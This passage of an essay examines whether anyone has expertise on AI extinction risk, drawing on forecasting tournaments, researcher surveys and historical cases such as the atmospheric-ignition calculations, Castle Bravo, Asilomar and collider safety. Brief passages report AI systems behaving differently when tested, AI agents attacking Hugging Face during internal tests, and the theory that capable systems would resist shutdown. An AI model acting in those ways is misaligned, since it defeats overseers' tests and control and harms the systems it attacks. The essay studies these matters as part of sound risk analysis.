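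People who disagree about extinction mostly accept such findings. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman interview podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction, and classified 82% of the pairs as reaching incompatible conclusions. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what, and rarely over current facts. For instance, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent machine, agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

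The reasons guests give in an interview may not be what convinced them, and opponents can share a mistaken belief. Still, one would expect this pattern from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since people agree where they get feedback and disagree where they don't. The claim that no experts exist is false if it covers what AI systems can do now. But the expertise is narrow. Someone who knows how well a system writes software may not know how it will behave in a hospital.

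### How fast AI will improve

Forecasters of AI progress get less feedback than the testers do, but they do find out when their predictions were wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, generalists who had scored among the best in earlier forecasting tournaments. The tournament had 172 questions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 with known answers.

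Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than most participants expected on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts. In July 2025, AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across these four questions, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

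If each group is treated as a single forecaster, each of these results favours the specialists by between two to one and four to one. Together, the four would favour them by about 65 to one if the questions were independent, but they were not, because the unexpectedly rapid improvement of AI models affected all of them. These results are some evidence that the specialists understood AI progress better than the superforecasters, but even the specialists had given each outcome less than a 50% chance.

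The specialists may simply have expected more change in whatever they studied. This made them less accurate than the superforecasters about green technology. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Specialists and superforecasters both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament. Yet individually they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median of all the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule that extended the trend. A novice who adopted the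 median forecast would have become much more accurate, but extending the trend would have helped at least as much.

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks people should hardly change their minds about AI risk when they learn what superforecasters believe. He would defer to someone with a visible record on the exact subject, someone whose arguments had repeatedly turned out to be correct, or members of a field that can check its own answers, such as mathematics. He thinks superforecasters meet none of these standards on AI. They have badly underestimated its progress, and the few he has talked to seemed intelligent and reasonable but knew little about it. They tend to argue that new technologies have hardly ever threatened humanity with extinction. Larsen thinks advanced AI is more like the arrival of a smarter species than another new technology.

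The tournament supports Larsen on the pace of progress. It can't show that he has chosen the right comparison for extinction, because the two sides dispute that and no event has settled it. Progress on tests may also be a poor guide to AI's practical effects, and Larsen knows of no systematic record of superforecasters' predictions about those effects. Superforecasters' defenders add that forecasting AI's effect on the world takes knowledge of regulation, business and technology, and that nobody has a proven record across all three.

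Superforecasters have also changed their minds since 2022. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, a monthly survey in which superforecasters, members of the public and 339 experts answer the same questions. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people from industry. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the April and May 2026 wave, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did. The criticism that superforecasters are slow to take AI seriously would therefore now apply to the experts too.

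That survey began to go out of date before it closed. When it opened on 20 April, the longest tasks that any AI system could complete with 80% success took a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR announced that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Fewer than two more doublings would bring it to eight hours.

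In the panel's first report, experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who had expected this so soon would have given a much higher figure, although the early result does not make the 60% forecast wrong.

People who forecast AI progress thus have some expertise, though not much. They have underestimated progress so often that a novice can improve on their forecasts by moving the predicted dates somewhat earlier, but this works only while the past remains a good guide. Some experts believe that AI systems will help to develop better AI systems and so cause an explosion of capabilities, a possibility that prompted the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About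 the Future of AI Research*. If these experts are right, forecasts based on past trends will fail when people most need good ones.

### Whether AI will cause a catastrophe

People who forecast catastrophes get no comparable feedback, and their estimates differ much more. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

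The organisers had hoped that discussion would narrow such gaps. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they expected the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce agreement. Participants worked in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others. The organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In 2023 another project brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, and their views did not move much closer either. On Lewis's account of modesty, people who regarded one another as equally good judges should have moved most of the way to a common figure, so the participants either did not regard one another as peers or were not modest.

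People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. AI might make both more dangerous, but an AI specialist has no special knowledge of nuclear strategy. Part of the disagreement may therefore reflect how readily people expect disaster in general, rather than what they know about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants' accuracy on the near-term questions had close to zero correlation with their views of the long-term risks. This removes the most obvious way of choosing between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%. It doesn't show that both estimates are worthless, because 38 questions are a small sample and few of them concerned AI. A second set of questions will have answers in 2030.

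In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel estimated the chance of a somewhat different outcome, in which AI directly causes more than a tenth of the people alive to die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progressed slowly. The figures rose to 5% and 10% if by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. People can therefore use evidence about the pace of progress to judge which of the experts' estimates applies. But nobody has tested whether rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely.

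Another group of experts sounds far more alarmed. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. The earlier panel's median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.08% and 1%, depending on how fast AI improved. Much of the difference may come from how "catastrophe" was defined, since the earlier panel's threshold was a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. Someone who read only one of the two studies would get a badly distorted idea of what experts believe.

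Smaller disasters might eventually give forecasters some of the feedback they lack. The same panel estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, and both thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to happen by 2035. Investigators could study the event and check who had predicted it, but forecasters would learn less from it about systems too capable for anyone to shut down.

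The institute has also asked its panel about AI's benefits. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters thought rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy, which some people might consider worth a small risk of catastrophe.

### How wording changes the answers

Surveys can reach many more specialists than tournaments, which involve dozens. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For a similar question about every occupation, the even-chance date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but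 they were 69 years apart.

The survey had four differently worded questions about extinction and similar outcomes. The median answer to one, about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", was 5%. The median answer to another, about only the chance that humans would cause such an outcome by failing to control AI, was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual need have been inconsistent, but as a group they do not seem to have based their estimates on a single view of the danger.

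Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, the project behind the survey, defends it in the project's *FAQ* by pointing out that the median was at least 5% on all four questions, so no choice of words made the typical researcher dismiss the danger. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the alarm came entirely from the phrasing, but it does not show that the numbers are accurate. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* quotes Grace and colleagues' own statement that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

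Only about 15% of the researchers invited to take the survey did so. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were asked from the perspective of people who expect AI to bring doom. If other sceptics also declined for this reason, the survey would overstate how worried AI researchers are.

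Who answers can matter much more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a median answer in the range 40–60%, about ten times the researchers' median. People who attend such an event are probably more worried about extinction by AI than most, and two more years of AI progress may also have raised their estimates.

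AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Researchers who keep bringing their forecasts forward are learning from events, as experts should, but they are also admitting that their previous forecasts were wrong. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That preference is partly a moral judgement, on which their training gives them no special authority.

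*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the survey's question in November 2026. With one run of each model, 54% of the variation in the answers reflected lasting differences between models and their settings, and the rest was chance. Averaging five runs raised this share to 85%. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and the models learned largely from what people had already written, so their 10% is hardly an independent opinion. AI models also have no more feedback on forecasts of human extinction than people do, although they have probably matched superforecasters on an ongoing test of short-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

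The estimates side by side:

| Who answered | Outcome | Median or typical estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
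| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

Even professional forecasters can misread such numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress a 23% chance by 2030, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. After critics noticed the problem, the institute corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

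### Whether these probabilities have any basis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate from a tested theory, as physicists do, but no such theory describes how a society would lose control of AI. The third is personal judgement, and they regard the resulting numbers as guesses that look more precise than they are. They don't think success in predicting elections or wars proves any skill at estimating the chance of something so rare.

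Calibration, the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events occur, is especially hard to check when the probabilities are small. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and a rival gives each of them 0.1%. The chance that none of the disasters will happen is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the rival is. If none happened, that would therefore favour the rival by only about 2.5 to one, even though their forecasts differ tenfold.

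One reply is that people need some estimate to act, and a rough number at least lets others question it. Verbal estimates can be too vague for that. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. A reader can't tell whether that means 2% or 40%, and nobody could ever score the estimate for accuracy.

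The objection also counts against reassuring estimates, such as LeCun's claim that the chance of extinction is effectively zero, because nobody has a sound basis for those either. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because they want governments to choose policies that make sense over a wide range of estimates. That approach works well for measures that impose little burden, such as requiring companies to report serious accidents. It helps much less with a ban on advanced AI, which might be wise if the chance of extinction is 10% and a serious mistake if it is one in a million. Governments will have trouble deciding on a ban without some view of the odds.

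Narayanan also co-wrote the expert panel's first report, which is consistent with his argument because most of the panel's questions will have answers that people can check. He and Kapoor make a strong case that nobody has shown expertise on the probability of extinction, but they give no reason to ignore specialists who test AI systems or predict their progress over the next year.

### Which field's experts count

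Anyone who studies expert opinion has to decide who counts as an expert. Grace and colleagues chose people who had published on AI, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes economists. Some people concerned about extinction would give most weight to AI safety researchers, because many other AI researchers have barely studied extinction risk.

Severin Field tested that claim in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people and received answers from 111, most of them academic researchers. He asked about "instrumental convergence", the theory that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The theory is central to many arguments about losing control of AI. Field's table of results shows that 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only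 the name. His abstract gives a conflicting figure, that only 21% had heard of it, but either way most were unfamiliar with the idea. A third had never heard of the AI alignment problem or knew only its name.

The respondents who were least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. On a scale from 1 to 5, academics gave an average rating of 2.93 to the statement that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while safety researchers gave it 1.29. Someone who has never heard the argument that a capable system might resist being turned off cannot have found a flaw in it, so their lack of concern is weak evidence against it.

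But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers and to choose safety research as a career. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably also more likely to believe in it, which is no evidence for astrology. A single survey cannot show how much of the link between knowledge and concern exists because concerned people seek out the knowledge. Only about ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship programme. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the technical side of machine learning, so each camp can accuse the other of not knowing the subject. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

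If safety research is a real discipline, its members should at least partly agree about what good work looks like. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compared judgements of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. They estimated that humans would match the experts' choices 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The best AI model they tested matched them 60% of the time.

Safety researchers thus share some standards, and Goldman thought credentials mean little without them. They could still share a mistake, as Benson-Tilsen believes many of them did when they followed Yudkowsky into technical research. People may also agree that an experiment looks promising without knowing how likely extinction is. The result is evidence against the claim that the field has no specialists, but it gives little help in deciding whose forecasts to believe.

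Fractionated expertise is a further reason to follow Lewis's advice and ask different specialists about different parts of the question. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: companies build a system capable of causing one, they fail to control it, and nobody stops it in time. Specialists might put the chance of the first at 50–90%, the second, given the first, at 5–40%, and the third, given both, at 10–50%. Multiplying these invented but plausible figures gives anything from 0.25% to 18%. Computer scientists could narrow the first range with the kinds of tests they already run, and people who study governments and emergencies could help with the third. The second is the hardest to narrow, because researchers can practise controlling only the systems that exist.

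## How experts handled earlier dangers without precedent

Physicists in 1942 could not yet test an atomic bomb, just as nobody today can practise controlling an AI system that does not exist yet. They still concluded correctly that a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. Scientists have since had mixed success in judging other new dangers, such as those from hydrogen bombs, gene splicing and particle colliders. Their success depended largely on what they could calculate or test.

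### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer met a small group of physicists in Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight others who attended, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller pointed out that a bomb would make the air around it hotter than anything on Earth had ever been. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made more nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread around the world.

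Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton later recalled that they both thought they needed further experiments to rule out the danger. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how easily nitrogen nuclei could overcome their electrical repulsion and fuse. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he told Horgan that he had found a runaway reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

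Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to the air with the energy that the hot air would lose as X-rays. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei fused far more readily than was likely and that every fusion released as much energy as the most dangerous kind. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at about 100 billion degrees, where the losses were only 1.6 times the gains. But to start a reaction that could spread, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to such a temperature, which would take more than a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb.

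The report still ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The Trinity test went ahead before anyone had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure this in the early 1950s. The measurements showed that fusion was even less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who made them, said nobody had told his team directly why the government wanted the data.

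Few people could check the original calculations. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously. But he objects that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, and that the physicists had a strong motive to find the bomb safe. He thinks they should have asked a second team to analyse the problem independently, and a "red team" to make the best case against going ahead. He also doubts that a handful of scientists from one country had the right to decide for everyone that the checking was good enough.

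The insiders varied in how sure they felt. Bethe told Horgan that before Trinity he was completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite, and worried only that the bomb might fizzle. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, saw the enormous flash and briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire. In October 1945 Teller wrote that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. But Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the earlier test sound riskier.

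Bethe also gave the public an argument that physicists outside the project could check without secret data. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article reposted in 2020, he pointed out that light nuclei react very slowly even inside stars, where conditions favour fusion far more than in the air around a bomb. The Sun would take several million years to use up its carbon if nuclear reactions did not replace it.

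### The "three in a million" figure

In a 1959 magazine feature, the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, quoted him as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. She added that calculation put the chance slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. In Buck's account, then, three in a million was first of all Compton's limit on acceptable risk, the *t* of the earlier comparison between *p* and *t*. Many accounts give this figure, which comes from Buck's feature, as the physicists' estimate of the chance and say that they went ahead.

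No known surviving calculation produced such a probability. The 1946 report compares rates of heating and cooling and gives no odds. When Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible", not a matter of probabilities, and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations, which might explain why he still worried about them. Horgan's article gives the odds as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure.

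If Compton did set that limit, he was making a moral decision for about 2.3 billion people, since a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. He had no special authority to make that decision, however good Bethe's physics was.

Bethe was right about the facts, and later work strengthened his case. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calculated that the ocean could ignite only if it held 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off. The largest bomb ever exploded was about 50 megatons. The ignition case is a counterexample to the claim that a danger without precedent can have no experts. Bethe had never seen an atomic bomb explode, but he understood fusion from his work on stars and could apply a theory that had already passed many tests.

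### Castle Bravo

In 1954, physicists from the same laboratory were badly wrong about a more ordinary question, the yield of a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that they expected the equivalent of 6 to 7 million tons of TNT. The bomb yielded 15 million. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

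The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. They supposedly treated lithium-7, the heavier of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb's fuel, as inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and this more than doubled the yield. Ord repeats this account, which also appears in histories of the bomb and in some of Los Alamos's own documents.

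Lithium-7 apparently does not explain why Bravo's yield was so much higher than predicted. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, confirm that physicists knew little about the reaction in which lithium-7 produces tritium. The estimate they published in March 1954 of how often it occurs was less than a sixth of the figure they reached by July. But when Bates and Chadwick's colleagues at Los Alamos simulated Bravo with modern computer programs, they found that lithium-7 added little to the yield. Physicists at Livermore got similar results with their own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but say that nobody may ever fully understand the error.

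Bravo had a partial precedent, because the United States had exploded a large hydrogen device in 1952. The designers had a good theory, experimental data and strong reasons to be careful, and they were still wrong about the yield by a factor of two. They knew at once that they had made a mistake, but many experts believed the wrong explanation for it for decades.

Ord argues that Bravo should reduce people's confidence in the ignition calculations, since the physicists made a serious error on a problem they had studied for longer. This is reasonable up to a point. A physicist predicting a yield aims for accuracy, so errors in either direction are likely, whereas Teller and his colleagues were trying to rule out a disaster and deliberately overstated the danger. A twofold error could have overturned their comparison at 100 billion degrees, where the margin was 1.6, but the bomb heated the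 air to only a few million degrees, at which fusion was much rarer. Bravo is better evidence about unforeseen mistakes than about Bethe's particular calculations.

### Gene splicing and Asilomar

Biologists had much less theory to rely on when they learned to move genes between species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg could not tell them, and postponed the experiment.

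In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists generally complied. The following February about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. Because they could not calculate the chance of an epidemic, they ranked experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched each rank with precautions, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms. They also proposed using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so that a technician's mistake would be less likely to harm anyone.

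The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into official guidelines in 1976. Researchers later found that most of the work was safer than they had feared. In one set of tests, published in 1979, government scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The government gradually relaxed the rules. The evidence that the work is safe includes direct tests of some of the risks, as well as the fact that no known epidemic has come from such experiments.

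Critics of Asilomar mostly object to who made the decisions and which issues they considered. The biologists who wanted to do the experiments chose the participants and the agenda. They concentrated on whether altered organisms might escape from laboratories and left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had made public policy in private. On Jasanoff's account of framing, the organisers had settled much of the matter by treating it as a question of laboratory safety, in which they were the experts.

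The organisers could reply that a narrower agenda let them agree in a few days on precautions that worked. Biologists knew most about bacteria, and they had volunteered to delay their own research, which people with a financial or professional interest seldom do. But their knowledge gave them no special authority on whether anyone should redesign human beings. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some gene-splicing work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of local residents to examine it. After months of hearing experts on both sides, the board let the research go ahead with extra precautions. The residents reached much the same conclusion as the biologists, but through a process the public had more reason to accept.

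### Particle colliders

Particle physicists had better theories than the biologists, but people suspected them more of judging their own case. Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself.

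Physicists answered that cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, often with more energy than any collider can produce. One weakness is that debris from a cosmic ray collision flies off at great speed, whereas debris from a head-on collision in a machine may be slow enough to linger. An influential 1999 analysis therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any dangerous debris would eventually fall into newly forming stars and make them explode, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see sets a limit on how often this happens. The analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion for each year of operation.

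The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so their own planet's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to repair the argument. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The correction made the danger look smaller, but nobody knew in advance that it would.

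The Large Hadron Collider, built by the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, prompted a similar dispute about microscopic black holes. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three lines of defence:

1. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost instantly.
2. If they did not evaporate, those made by cosmic rays would probably be electrically charged, and matter would slow them down and trap them. The Earth's survival would then show that they are harmless.
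3. Even if they were stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Mangano and most other members of the group that wrote CERN's 2008 safety report worked there. The legal scholar Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), considers what a judge should do when asked to stop the collider. Judges cannot check the physics, so they need expert witnesses. But nearly everyone qualified to assess the collider was a particle physicist with a stake in it, because it was the field's main hope of new discoveries. A US federal court dismissed one such lawsuit in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, so it never had to weigh the evidence.

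The physicists had a stake in the collider, but that did not make them wrong. They would also have died in a disaster, and they published their arguments for astronomers and other physicists to examine, which was a great improvement on 1942. The collider has run since 2009 without harm, but survival alone is weak evidence that the critics were mistaken, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave.

### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

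*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists have published no odds of a black hole disaster, but that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. People make mistakes in far more than one argument out of 10⁴⁰, so the chance of an error in the reasoning behind this figure is vastly greater than the figure itself.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this thought into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Everyone else wants to know P(X), which also depends on what happens if the argument is unsound:

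P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in ten thousand chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in ten million chance that the argument is flawed and disaster follows. Adding the report's one in a billion barely changes this, so the total risk is about a hundred times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

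A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they examined them all as closely as leading journals do. The 1999 analysis of strange matter took about 30 steps, and even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. An argument can fail because the theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or someone makes an arithmetic error. Ord and colleagues use Bravo as their example of a bad model and wrongly blame lithium-7, but their reasoning still holds because Bravo's designers did make a serious mistake of some kind.

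The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculate that if people would accept an average of 1,000 deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the argument had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume this without a further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final. A physicist could answer that a flawed proof of safety leaves the world as safe as it was before. The flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found turned out to be harmless. Choosing a figure for P(X|not A) requires some idea of how plausible the disaster was before the safety argument was made, and that may again require an expert.

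The formula also doesn't rule out every new activity. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The method matters when somebody has described a plausible way for the disaster to happen. In the earlier example, even a reader who gave the method only a 10% chance of being right would put the risk at about one in a hundred million, ten times the report's figure.

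The best remedy for flawed arguments is to have several independent ones. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's three lines of defence are therefore more reassuring than one longer calculation. But arguments can fail together if they share an assumption, or if the people who check them all want the same answer. Ord and colleagues recommend that a second team try to show that the risk is real, and that the two teams take turns criticising each other's work.

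### How far these cases apply to AI

AI companies share three problems with the earlier experts. Much of the evidence is inside the companies, as it was inside the Manhattan Project. Many of the people who understand the systems best are paid to build them. Like Asilomar's organisers, the companies can define safety as whatever they know how to test. Publishing their safety arguments and paying outsiders to look for flaws in those arguments would help with all three problems, whether or not extinction is likely.

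The main difference is that Bethe and the collider physicists had an accepted theory to calculate from, whereas nobody has one for losing control of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. There is also no natural record of superhuman AI comparable to the billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions that the collider physicists could cite.

AI is closer to gene splicing, where scientists also lacked a theory but could learn from experiments. They could test whether a weakened bacterium survived and relax the rules if it did not. Developers can likewise restrict what an AI system may do and test it before release. The comparison weakens as systems improve, because an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently during it, which a bacterium can't do. Containment has also already failed, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests.

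The estimates also differ in size. Collider physicists argued about risks of one in a billion or less, whereas AI specialists typically give figures of a few per cent. Some people dismiss worries about AI as "Pascal's mugging", in which someone wins an argument by attaching a tiny probability to an enormous harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It adds that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements. The engineers who correctly warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on.

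When estimates are as high as these, Ord and colleagues' formula can also lower them. Suppose an argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone gives a probability of 99%, but a reader thinks the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed and would put the risk at 5% if it is. The reader's estimate should then be about 71%, which is still very high but well short of certainty. Someone who found the argument less convincing could arrive at a much lower figure.

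Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, has compared today's AI race with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, Zhao says, thought they might ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. This is unfair to the physicists, who did the calculation and satisfied themselves that ignition would not happen, although they should have let more people check their work. An AI company that released a system while its own scientists put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent would be taking a risk that Compton, according to Buck, said he would have refused.

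## Whether an outsider can tell which experts to trust

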